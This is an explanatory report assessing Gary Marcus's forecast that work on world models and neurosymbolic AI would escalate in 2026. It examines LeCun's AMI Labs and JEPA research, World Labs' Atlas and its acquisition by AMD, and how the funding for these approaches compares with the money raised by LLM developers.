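# Gary Marcus's 2026 prediction about world models and neurosymbolic AI

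## What Marcus predicted and how it can be scored

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and one of the best-known critics of the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2014 he founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. He now writes the newsletter Marcus on AI.

In December 2025 Marcus posted "six or seven predictions for 2026" in the newsletter. Most were sceptical. He expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people at any kind of mental work) would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, that household robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that Wall Street would lose confidence in generative AI. One prediction, a single sentence long, was more hopeful: "Work on new approaches such as world models and neurosymbolic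 will escalate."

The post appeared by 22 December 2025, when a litigation-support blog published an entry about it, *6-7 AI Predictions from subject matter expert Gary Marcus* (2025).

Marcus didn't specify an amount, a company or a test in the sentence, and he didn't mention money. Readers often go beyond what he wrote and take it as a forecast that investment and attention would move away from the large language models behind today's chatbots. The rest of the post partly supports this interpretation, since Marcus was pleased that the field was no longer "all LLMs all the time".

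### A pushed cup, predicted three ways

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, meaning a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Scaling means improving a model mainly by using more computing power, data and parameters.

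Suppose someone pushes a cup across a table and a computer has to predict where it goes. An LLM is trained on text that includes many passages in which cups slide off tables, so it predicts that the cup will fall to the floor and break. That answer is usually right. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet World Science, opens with nearly the same case: a chatbot answers a question about a falling glass with seven or eight hundred words on potential energy and stress waves, while a child of five or six just says it broke. Critics mostly accept the chatbot's answer but doubt how it was reached. In an article on a Goldman Sachs report, Fortune (2026) described what is missing as an internal sense of "the weight, the trajectory, or the consequence".

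A world model is a part of an AI system that represents how an environment works and predicts what will happen in it, including after an action. Quanta Magazine likened this representation to a "computational snow globe". Engineers might, for example, train a world model on thousands of videos of sliding objects. Given a cup's position and speed and the force of a push, the model computes where the cup will be a fraction of a second later. It then uses each result to compute the next, until the cup stops or falls. A robot with such a model can simulate ten different pushes and carry out one that leaves the cup on the table.

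Symbolic AI works with explicit symbols, rules, programs or logic that a person can read. For the cup, a programmer could write the school-physics rule that an object sliding at speed v, on a surface with friction coefficient μ, stops after a distance of v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second and a μ of 0.3, it stops after about 17 centimetres. If the edge is 10 centimetres away, a second rule implies that the cup falls, and a third that a china cup falling onto tiles breaks. Anyone can check each step, but somebody has to write more rules for a wet patch, a tablecloth or a cup that tips over instead of sliding.

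Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic methods. Here, a neural network could estimate the cup's position and speed from a camera image and pass the numbers to the written rules. There are small working examples. Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a purely symbolic system from 2026, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It tackles the visual puzzles of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2 by searching for a compact program that fits the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. When Case and Danger combined it with the previous year's leading neural entry, the combined system reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, and they report that it beats either part alone. They call their work a proof of concept and don't want the field to return to purely symbolic methods.

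### What counts as a world model

A world model can consist of written rules, patterns learned from data, or both. Marcus wants both. Shortly before he posted his predictions, Marketplace, an American public-radio programme, interviewed him and summarised his position as a call for systems in which humans partly program the rules of the world into the algorithms. Vincent Sitzmann, a computer-vision researcher at MIT, uses the term to mean something close to the opposite. *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026) quotes him as admiring world models because they "skirt all conventional intermediate representations", the hand-designed steps his field used to rely on. Work by either man would count as work on world models, though they disagree about building in rules by hand, which Marcus has advocated for decades.

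Products called world models differ as much as the theories do. Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, turns a text prompt into a consistent three-dimensional scene. Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, produces an environment that a user can explore for a few minutes. Both companies call these products world models, but 蒋 considers Marble essentially a 3D video generator and Genie 3 a video-game simulator. 蒋 reserves the term for a mechanism inside an agent that predicts the results of its actions before it acts. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 is closer to this definition. Its developers trained it on recordings of people playing Minecraft, and it then practised inside its own learned simulation until it could mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions.

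"World model" can also mean whatever an LLM may have formed internally as a by-product of predicting text. If LLMs already contain decent world models, the contrast in Marcus's sentence becomes less clear. The evidence 蒋 cites suggests they don't. In a 2024 study, a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis gave sensible routes but did badly when the researchers asked for detours. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* draws the general lesson that a model can predict sequences remarkably well without having learned the world that produced them. However, a result about one model in 2024 doesn't settle what much stronger systems contain in 2026.

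Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has complained about how loosely the term "world model" is used. She thinks it has come to stand for everything current AI systems lack, and she worries that the industry will use it as a catch-all label for the gap between today's AI and AGI. Her remarks come from an English article, "Could a new approach to AI finally deliver artificial general intelligence?", which 蒋 adapted into Chinese in August 2026. She does not object to the idea itself. In *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, published in *Science*, Mitchell (2023) wrote that people have "abstracted models of the physical and social worlds" in their heads, that these reflect causes and not just correlations, and that AI seemed to lack them.

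If a company that made video generators in 2025 calls them world models in 2026, a count of "work on world models" will go up even though nobody has done anything new.

### Why he expected it

Marcus gave his reasons in the same post. He wrote that LLMs "still aren't reliable" and that GPT-5, OpenAI's big release of 2025, had not solved hallucination, the tendency of these systems to state falsehoods confidently. He thought many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns, with each further increase in computing power bringing less improvement. He also wrote that neurosymbolic AI was already "starting to rise".

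Marcus had made all of these points before. In his predictions for 2025, he dated his argument about scaling to 2022, when he warned that "scaling laws" (the regular relation between a model's size and its performance) were generalisations that would hold only for a time, not laws of physics. He traced his list of weak spots, including reasoning and factual accuracy, to a book he published in 2001.

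Marcus's point about diminishing returns has held up poorly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly all forecasters, himself included, had predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd had named four drivers of progress: the initial training on text, reinforcement learning (further training by reward), extra computing time while a model works on an answer, and software that lets models act as agents. By his account, all four kept working. Marcus could reply that only the first is "pure" scaling, the phrase he has usually been careful to use. That is a fair point about the wording, but anyone who relied on "diminishing returns" to predict what LLM-based systems would do in 2026 would have been wrong.

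Marcus still makes the point about reliability. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, September 2026), he lists not making things up as something that people can usually do and machines struggle with.

Marcus's prediction can come true even if his reasons for it are wrong, because investors with plenty of money can fund both LLMs and alternatives to them. But rapid LLM progress does weaken the idea that the alternatives would take money away from LLMs.

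### His record for 2025

Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Outside checks of single items mostly agree with him. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of AI forecasts, Taylor marked as correct the prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the ten challenges in Marcus's bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport supports another prediction, that agents would get a lot of hype and stay unreliable, though he makes an exception for coding tools. He describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu.

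The seventeen predictions were fairly safe, though. Nine predict that something will "continue", such as copyright lawsuits, hallucinations or thin profits. For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual survey that publishes its grading rules, counts 33 of its 69 forecasts as full hits, or 48%. Its editors set out to make predictions that could fail, which probably explains more of the gap than any difference in foresight.

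The 2025 list also contained an earlier version of this prediction: "Neurosymbolic AI will become much more prominent." Marcus gave it only medium confidence, so the score of sixteen out of seventeen excludes it and is no evidence of how well he forecasts this topic.

In the last item of his post, Marcus predicted that his 2026 predictions would be less accurate than the previous year's "for a happy reason": the field had become more fluid and open-minded, and was therefore harder to predict. His prediction about world models is the only one that this change makes more likely to be right.

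### Three readings

The weak reading, which is the prediction as written, is that work on these approaches will increase in 2026. It would be true if there were more papers, products, research staff or new companies than in 2025, and false if activity stayed flat or fell. "Escalate" suggests more than a slight rise, but Marcus set no threshold.

The middle reading is that money and attention for these approaches increase markedly. It requires funding well above the 2025 level, spread over more than one company, and signs that large AI firms and the general press have taken up the subject. Funding close to the 2025 level, or one huge investment alone, would count against it. By May 2026, Fortune (2026) had reported that Li and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had each raised roughly $1 billion for their companies.

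On the strong reading, these approaches take a larger share of money and attention at the expense of LLM scaling. Large investments in world models can't establish this alone, because a share depends on the total. In a hypothetical case where spending on the new approaches rises from $1 billion to $3 billion while spending on LLMs rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the middle reading is true, but the new approaches' share stays at about 1%. If they instead reach $4 billion and LLMs reach $200 billion, their share doubles to about 2%, but LLM spending has doubled too, so it is hard to say the gain came at the expense of LLMs. The strong reading requires both a rising share and some sign that the money left LLM scaling or would otherwise have gone there.

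Neurosymbolic AI makes the division even harder to draw, because an LLM that calls on a symbolic program belongs on both sides. Marcus had already argued in a post that two LLM products, o3 and Grok 4, had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI".

### How much of a risk was it?

On the weak reading, Marcus risked very little, because the trend had started before he wrote. Digital Disruption Chair's *Should AI Learn to Dream to Achieve AGI?* lists the earlier events: $230 million for World Labs in 2024, Genie 3 in August 2025, Marble in November, and LeCun's departure from Meta that autumn. In September 2025, Quanta Magazine had counted LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio among those who think world models are essential. It's hard to imagine anyone in December 2025 betting that work on world models was about to level off.

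His premise was not unusual either. Yoon wrote in *2026 Predictions* of an "increasingly widespread consensus" that progress from scaling alone was slowing, but expected frontier research to continue through any market crash.

The strong reading would have been a risky prediction, since informed people were predicting the opposite. In Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026*, editor Shakeel Hashim forecast that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic would keep soaring and that talk of an AI slowdown would be "firmly put to bed" by the end of the year. The middle reading was less risky but not safe, because in December 2025 it was clear that new money was coming but not how much.

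### No scorecard yet

Nobody, including Marcus, appears to have published a scorecard for the 2026 list. The nearest thing is davegoldblatt's dataset in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, for which Claude and ChatGPT graded 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter. They graded more of his checkable claims right than wrong, and he did best when he was specific and technical. But the grading stops at 2 March 2026, two months into the year he was forecasting. Taylor, who prefers specific predictions, recorded only one from Marcus's 2026 list, about household robots. The posts Marcus published between mid-October and about 10 November 2026 deal largely with the markets and AI companies' finances, and none has a title indicating a review of his predictions. He graded his 2025 list in December, so he may grade the 2026 list within weeks.

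## Yann LeCun's AMI Labs

Yann LeCun developed the convolutional neural network, which phone cameras and medical scanners still use, in the late 1980s and later won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. He spent twelve years at Meta, five as founding director of its research lab, FAIR, and seven as chief AI scientist, according to Introl's *World Models Race 2026*. In June 2025 Meta put its AI work under a new division led by Alexandr Wang and, as Cyprus Mail (2026) reported, pushed harder into LLMs. In November LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

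LeCun's forecast went much further than Marcus's. At an MIT symposium, he said that world models would be the dominant AI architecture within three to five years and that nobody "in their right mind" would then use today's kind of LLM (Tech Brew, 2025).

By December he was reportedly seeking about €500 million at a valuation of €3 billion, before his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, had launched a product. Meta planned a partnership but no investment, and Fortune (2025) noted that the valuation had added to worries about an AI bubble. On 10 March 2026, a few weeks after World Labs had raised a similar sum, AMI announced a seed round (a start-up's first large fundraising) of $1.03 billion, far more than he had reportedly sought. Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the company's value at $3.5 billion before the new money,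 which implies that the new investors own about 23% of it.

Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office co-led the round, and Nvidia and Samsung also invested. The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* reports that AMI had about a dozen employees at the time, in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore. Alexandre LeBrun, who previously ran the health-AI company Nabla, is chief executive. LeCun is executive chairman and remains a professor at New York University.

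### The case against LLMs

LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but he denies that scaling them up will produce human-level intelligence. He called that idea "simply false" in an interview quoted in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

His argument starts from a difference between text and sensor data. Text is made of pieces from a fixed list, so an LLM can give every piece a probability and, if ten words could plausibly come next, spread the probability over all ten. Camera data is "continuous, high-dimensional, and noisy", as AMI Labs puts it on its website. In a film of the cup sliding across the table, the next frame will show the cup's new position, but also the flicker of a lamp, the grain of the camera sensor and leaves moving outside the window. Nobody could list all the possible next frames. A model that has to predict every pixel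 uses much of its capacity on leaves and grain, which are unpredictable and don't affect whether the cup falls.

LeCun concludes that a generative model of the world, one that tries to predict every detail, "will fail". That seems too strong, since DeepMind's Dreamer 4 is a generative model and it learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft. The weaker claim that predicting pixels wastes effort is easier to accept.

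He also says that LLMs cannot really plan or predict the consequences of their actions. This is hard to defend for software in late 2026, given the progress in LLM-based agents that Todd describes. LeCun's better examples are about the physical world. At a conference in Paris in July, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

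### How a JEPA learns and plans

LeCun proposed his alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in 2022. A JEPA predicts a compact description of the next frame and never tries to draw the frame itself. A simple version is LeWorldModel, from March 2026, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) describe in *LeWorldModel*. It learns from recordings of frames and actions, without rewards or task labels. For each pair of frames, training works like this:

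1. A neural network called the encoder turns the current frame into a code, z₁, which is a list of 192 numbers.
2. The same encoder turns the next frame into a second code, z₂.
3. Another network, the predictor, receives z₁ and the action that came between the frames, such as a small push to the right. It outputs a guess, ẑ₂, at the second code.
4. The training program computes the squared distance between the guess and the real code, ‖ẑ₂ − z₂‖², and adjusts both networks to reduce it.

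The error is measured between codes, so the encoder would only increase it by recording the leaves outside the window, because the predictor can't predict how they will move.

The model can get a perfect score without learning anything about the cup. If the encoder gives every frame the same code, say 192 zeros, the predictor can output 192 zeros every time and make no error. Researchers call this collapse. To avoid it, earlier JEPAs used ready-made encoders or had to balance as many as seven training terms against each other.

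LeWorldModel needs only one extra term, called SIGReg, so that training minimises

‖ẑ₂ − z₂‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z),

where Z is a batch of codes and λ, normally 0.1, sets the weight of the penalty. To calculate SIGReg, the program projects the codes onto 1,024 random directions and tests how far the numbers along each one depart from a bell curve. Identical codes all land on a single point in every direction, which looks nothing like a bell curve, so collapse incurs a large penalty.

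A robot can then plan by trying out actions inside the model. Someone supplies a picture of the goal, such as the cup in the middle of the table, and the encoder turns it into a code. A planning program draws many random sequences of actions, runs each through the predictor, and measures how far the last predicted code is from the goal's code. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first few actions of the best plan before looking again and replanning, because prediction errors accumulate with each imagined step.

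LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, an earlier system that uses a large pretrained vision model. In simulation, it beat DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block into position (the Push-T task) but did slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions.

### How well JEPAs worked in 2026

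LeWorldModel came from LeCun's academic circle, not from AMI, and he signed the paper as a New York University professor. A late-May preprint with an unfavourable result for JEPAs also came from that circle rather than AMI. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of Push-T at a time and measured how often planning still succeeded. LeWorldModel succeeded in 50.8% of attempts with nothing changed, but in only 6.0% with a new background colour, 22.0% with a new block colour and 20.0% with a new block size. Two other world models also did worse under most of the changes, and the team concluded that current world models are brittle.

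This is awkward for LeCun's argument, because JEPAs predict codes so that they can ignore irrelevant details, and the colour behind a block is irrelevant to pushing it. An experiment in the March paper had looked more reassuring, because LeWorldModel's prediction error jumped when an object teleported but didn't rise significantly when one changed colour. However, the May experiments showed that prediction error is a poor guide to whether a plan will succeed. The models were small and had learned from narrow data, so broader training might fix part of the problem.

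Tech Times also reported on a second late-May preprint, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026). In it, LeCun's team proved that LeJEPA, the recipe that SIGReg comes from, learns an accurate representation of the world under certain conditions. According to Miller's summary in *LeJEPA* (2026), the hidden quantities behind the images must follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and evolve in a consistent way. The team verified parts of the proof in the proof checker Lean and entered some standard results as axioms.

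Many ordinary quantities don't meet the first condition. A cup's height above the floor doesn't, for example, because the cup is nearly always either on the table or on the floor. The bell-curve penalty may also hurt performance in practice. LeWorldModel did worse than its rivals on the simplest task in the March paper, moving between two rooms, and its developers suspect that the penalty is poorly suited to such simple environments.

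*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou et al., 2026), a June paper co-authored by LeCun, adapts the world model during planning and acting instead of freezing it after training. This is one way to address a model's failures when conditions change.

The largest improvement came in October from *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026). Planners that start from random actions waste most of their guesses, especially in contact tasks, where a gripper that stops just short of an object doesn't move it. LeWAM therefore learns to predict the next code and, at the same time, to propose actions like those in its training recordings. The planner starts from these proposals and adjusts them to bring the predicted final code closer to the goal.

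In simulation, this raised the success rate on contact-rich tasks from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs to 89.7%. On four tasks with the goal 100 steps away, the rate rose from 10.9% for LeWorldModel to 46.2%. LeWAM also produced plans about 32 times faster.

The results on a physical robot were much weaker. Fu and colleagues gave each system 30 attempts at each of three tasks, and LeWAM succeeded in 30 of the 90 (33.3%). Diffusion Policy, an established method that copies demonstrations, succeeded in 35, and π0.5, a model that combines vision, language and action, succeeded in 26. With so few attempts, the differences between the systems don't mean much. The robot carried out LeWAM's proposed actions without first testing them inside the model, so the experiment didn't test whether planning with LeWAM works outside simulation.

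LeCun is not an author of LeWAM, which lists four universities as its authors' affiliations, but not AMI. However, one author, Randall Balestriero of Brown University, appears as an AMI researcher on other papers, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026).

The paper most clearly attributable to AMI is *H-JEPA* (2026), also from October. All five authors, including LeCun, Balestriero and AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat, list AMI as their affiliation. According to French Tech Journal, most earlier papers by AMI's staff had ties to previous employers. H-JEPA addresses another of LeWorldModel's limits, its short planning horizon, by stacking several JEPAs. The lowest predicts the near future in detail, while higher ones predict further ahead, drop fast-changing features and set subgoals for the level below. With three levels, success in a simulated maze rose from 18% to 73%. H-JEPA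 also improved planning on recorded videos of real robots, but it has yet to be tested controlling a physical one.

Better evidence from hardware comes from Meta. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained JEPA world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. French Tech Journal attributes RoboJEPA to AMI, but the researchers did the work at Meta. One of the senior authors, Mahmoud Assran, has since joined AMI.

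The researchers found that prediction error falls along a regular curve, L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E. Here C is the computing power used in training, E is the error that no amount of computing removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A real robot arm that used the models to plan also grasped, lifted and placed objects better when the models were larger. With models of at least 2 billion parameters, the arm reliably kept its gripper closed after grasping an object, while with smaller models it often dropped the object.

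So JEPAs also seem to benefit from scaling. If that holds, world models are an alternative to LLMs but not to scaling, and their developers could end up spending their funding on the same kinds of chips.

### Still no product

In September 2026 Rabbat, AMI's vice president for world models, told a conference audience that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not publicly discussing product plans. TechCrunch reported this in an article on secrecy among world-model companies, summarised in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. ClawBeat describes the secrecy as a way to avoid attracting rivals, but a company that did not yet have a plan would look the same from outside.

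In mid-October, AMI's news was still about papers and staff. Assran joined as a founding scientist in Montreal, and an employee who had been there since November 2025 under another title became vice president of finance.

### Only the world-model half

AMI's work fits even Jiang's strict definition of a world model, because the system predicts before it acts. But Marcus's prediction also named neurosymbolic AI, and AMI's work offers little support for that part.

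A programmer can edit the school-physics rule for a sliding cup directly. LeWorldModel represents a frame as 192 numbers, with no labels showing which ones represent the cup or the table. Maes and colleagues had to train a simple linear readout to recover the Push-T block's position from these numbers, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.986 with the true values. Because the model has no line to rewrite, someone would have to train it on recordings of wet patches to teach it about them.

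A robot that plans with a JEPA is already a hybrid in a loose sense, because its planner is an explicit search program written by people, and search is an old technique of symbolic AI. However, the planner contains no stated facts about cups or tables. The H-JEPA paper suggests linking the higher-level codes to language so that people could give goals in words. That would be a small step towards symbols, but a goal stated in words is not a rule about how the world works.

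LeCun and Marcus have disagreed for years about how much built-in machinery AI needs, and they debated the question at New York University in 2017. They agree that LLMs alone are not enough, but Marcus wants people to write some of the rules into the system, while LeCun expects networks to learn the structure they need from data. AMI's $1.03 billion in funding is therefore good evidence that work on world models increased in 2026, but its investors have, if anything, bet against Marcus on neurosymbolic AI.

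## World Labs and the division of money and attention

Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, spent 2026 building a generative model of the world, the kind of model that LeCun predicts will fail. In November, the chipmaker AMD bought the company for $8.2 billion.

Li is a computer scientist at Stanford University, best known for ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that helped make modern neural networks possible. She co-founded World Labs in 2024 on the belief that "language alone isn't sufficient", and she agrees with LeCun and Marcus on this point. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes the words from a post she wrote.

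### From $1 billion to $8.2 billion

World Labs began the year by letting outside programmers build Marble into their own software (World Labs, *Announcing the World API*, 2026). On 18 February it announced $1 billion in new funding from investors including AMD, AMD's rival Nvidia and the design-software company Autodesk (World Labs, 2026). The round valued World Labs at $5 billion, according to Deutscher's *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B* (2026). In July the company bought SceniX, a start-up whose software trains robots in realistic virtual worlds.

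On 28 September, World Labs (2026) said it had signed an agreement to join AMD. The $8.2 billion price was 64% above World Labs' February valuation. The company had about 70 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026), so the price was about $117 million per employee. Lilly (2026), in *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*, calls it the second-largest acquisition in AMD's history.

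AMD announced on Monday 16 November, seven weeks after the agreement, that the deal had closed (EconoTimes, *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team*, 2026). Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) still gives the price as $8.2 billion. Li is now AMD's chief scientist and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su. Li's team will continue its research on models and advise AMD's engineers on future chips.

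The price shows that a large company badly wanted this team. It is much weaker evidence of funding for world models, because the $8.2 billion went to World Labs' shareholders rather than to research. AMD hasn't said what it will spend on the work.

AMD also paid entirely in its own shares, which had nearly tripled in 2026 because investors expect the company to profit from AI spending. Much of that spending is on LLMs, so World Labs' owners swapped a stake in an alternative to LLMs for a stake in a company that benefits when LLM developers buy its chips.

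### What Atlas takes in and produces

World Labs introduced Atlas, its main model of the year, on 1 September. Atlas accepts text, images, video, 3D data, and the exact position and angle of a camera. It produces images, 360-degree panoramas, 3D scenes and up to a minute of high-resolution video.

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) calls the model a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". "Multimodal" refers to the mix of inputs. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's LLMs. An autoregressive model generates its output piece by piece, each depending on what came before, much as an LLM writes text. In diffusion, a network makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step.

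Suppose a developer photographs a table with a cup on it from two sides. Atlas encodes both photos into a context, the LLM developers' term for the material a model uses when it generates something new. Unlike an LLM, Atlas attaches each photo to a position in space. The developer then specifies a third camera position, perhaps behind the cup, and Atlas generates the view from there. If neither photo shows the back of the cup, Atlas makes up a plausible one.

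World Labs openly acknowledges that Atlas guesses at what its photos don't show. In one of the company's examples, Atlas receives a single ground-level photo of a garden and produces an aerial view in which the garden is accurate and everything around it is invented. A second photo adds the real cottage next to the garden, and a third adds the main house, making the whole scene accurate. The company says two or three photos are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction, and Atlas can use more than a hundred. Invented details are fine in a film or a game, but they are a problem in a copy of a warehouse where a robot is supposed to learn its way around.

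Robot training is nevertheless one of the main uses. Developers often train a robot's software in a simulation. Deutscher writes that Atlas can build a virtual copy of a factory or warehouse from a few photos, including moving parts such as conveyor belts. Atlas also supplies depth data, which help the software locate objects.

World Labs released Atlas to developers on 12 November, four days before the AMD deal closed. In one tool, Viewfinder, users upload overlapping photos and move a virtual camera through the result. They can export video clips or "Gaussian splats". *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation* (Foroudian, 2026) describes these splats as point clouds that a computer can display from any viewpoint. In another tool, Chisel, users block out walls and objects as plain shapes, and Atlas fills in the appearance. World Labs ended the year with a product on sale, while AMI was still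 not discussing its plans for one.

Atlas is probably not a world model in the strict sense. The September announcement lists four tasks: generating views from a chosen camera position, reconstructing real places, simulating space and time from video, and making images. None of them is predicting what an action will do. A developer can turn Atlas's splats into a mesh, a surface made of small flat pieces, and load it into an ordinary game engine. If someone then pushes the cup, the engine calculates where it stops, using physics rules that programmers wrote. This combination is closer to what Marcus has in mind than Atlas alone.

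### An alternative to text, but not to scaling

World Labs describes Atlas in terms that OpenAI could also use for its LLMs. The company says that Atlas is "built to scale" and that its performance improves with more computing power in training, a trend it expects to continue.

Computing power was also a reason for the sale. Li told Bloomberg Television that the start-up's need for it had grown with its ambitions, and the company wrote in its announcement that faster progress required "scaling our efforts, scaling our reach, and getting closer to the hardware".

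Other developers have the same need. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’*, writes that world models take far more computing power to train than today's language models because they learn from high-resolution video. This is very unlikely to be true of total spending so far, since a company with $1 billion can't outspend OpenAI on chips. But running these models is expensive. Each person using Odyssey 2, a world model from the Californian start-up Odyssey, needs a whole Nvidia H200 chip, which can cost up to $40,000.

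Atlas learns from much more than text but, like RoboJEPA, it benefits from scaling. Since it is not an LLM, money spent on it still counts towards the new approaches' share.

### Who else is building them

Google followed Genie 3 with a research preview called Project Genie. Nvidia develops its own world models at its Cosmos Lab and works with Wayve, a start-up that uses world models for self-driving cars. Decart, in Tel Aviv, concentrates on speed, so that its video reacts to the user frame by frame. Niantic Spatial builds models of real places from more than 30 billion images and 3D scans, largely contributed by Pokémon Go players.

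Newer companies are also seeking money. The Information reported that Joel Jang, who had worked on Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, was seeking tens of millions of dollars for Dream Labs, and that Sherry Yang, of New York University and Google DeepMind, had spoken to investors about $100 million for One World AI. Both founders were still in talks, so neither amount can be included in a total of money raised yet.

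The largest uncertainty is Project Prometheus, a company backed by Jeff Bezos. According to *Startup Funding Continued On A Tear In November* (Teare, 2025), it raised $6.2 billion in November 2025 to work on "physical intelligence". That is three times what AMI and World Labs raised together in 2026. Physical intelligence overlaps heavily with world models, but it could also cover engineering software or robots without world models. A total of about $10 billion for the whole field over 18 months is plausible if it includes Prometheus, but the other known rounds come to a fraction of that.

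The same question applies on a larger scale to robotics companies, which took in at least $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). But that sum also pays for motors, factories and sales staff.

### How large is the share?

The narrowest count is the safest place to start. AMI's $1.03 billion and World Labs' $1 billion make $2.03 billion.

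LLM developers raised far more. OpenAI closed a $122 billion round at the end of March, at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion on 28 May, at $965 billion. Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American venture investment, reports both rounds, and Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026) confirms Anthropic's. The two rounds total $187 billion. Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, counted $217 billion for the two companies in the first half of the year, including their other rounds.

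Start-ups of all kinds raised $679 billion worldwide from January to September, according to a Crunchbase figure cited by Huxiu, whose summary box mistakenly presents it as the American total. Crunchbase's quarterly reports give a similar total of $669 billion, with $510 billion for the first half and $159 billion for the third quarter. The $10 billion difference is probably from rounds that Crunchbase learned about late. Another data company, CB Insights, counted $698.3 billion for the same nine months, of which $495.5 billion went to AI companies, as Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reported.

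| Compared with | Amount | Share of AMI and World Labs ($2.03 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's $122 billion and Anthropic's $65 billion rounds | $187 billion | 1.1% |
| All funding of OpenAI and Anthropic, January to June (Riley, from Crunchbase) | $217 billion | 0.9% |
| AI start-ups worldwide, January to September (Kommersant, from CB Insights) | $495.5 billion | 0.4% |
| All start-ups worldwide, January to September (Huxiu, from Crunchbase) | $679 billion | 0.3% |

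A third organisation, PitchBook, counted $515.8 billion for the same period, but only for American companies. PitchBook and Crunchbase follow different rules about what to include, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give a reliable total for the rest of the world.

The percentages are too low for the field as a whole because they leave out Decart, Odyssey, Niantic Spatial, Prometheus and every robotics company. More importantly, they leave out research inside large companies. Google, Nvidia and Meta have all published or released world models without needing to raise venture capital. A Google team with a few thousand chips could easily outspend a start-up, and its spending would not appear in any of these tables.

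But venture totals also leave out money spent on LLMs. Google pays for Gemini, its family of LLMs, out of its own revenue too, and the totals don't include what Anthropic has raised since it went public. Anthropic began selling shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Batch's *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO* (2026). A full accounting would add large sums to both the world-model and LLM totals, and nothing suggests that it would bring them close to each other.

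Valuations follow a similar pattern. AMD's price for World Labs and AMI's valuation after its seed round total about $12.7 billion, or 0.5% of the most recent valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. World Labs' valuation rose by 64% between February and September, and Anthropic's rose by about 55% between May and November.

### More money than in 2025, but perhaps not a larger share

Funding for World Labs and AMI clearly rose sharply in 2026. The two companies raised $2.03 billion in the first three months of the year. World Labs had raised $230 million in 2024, and neither company appears to have closed a large round in 2025.

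It is harder to say whether world-model companies' share of AI funding grew, because funding for other companies grew too. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) put global venture funding at $469 billion for all of 2025, and the 2026 total had passed that by the end of September. AI companies raised 2.8 times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025, so world-model companies had to raise 2.8 times as much just to keep the same share.

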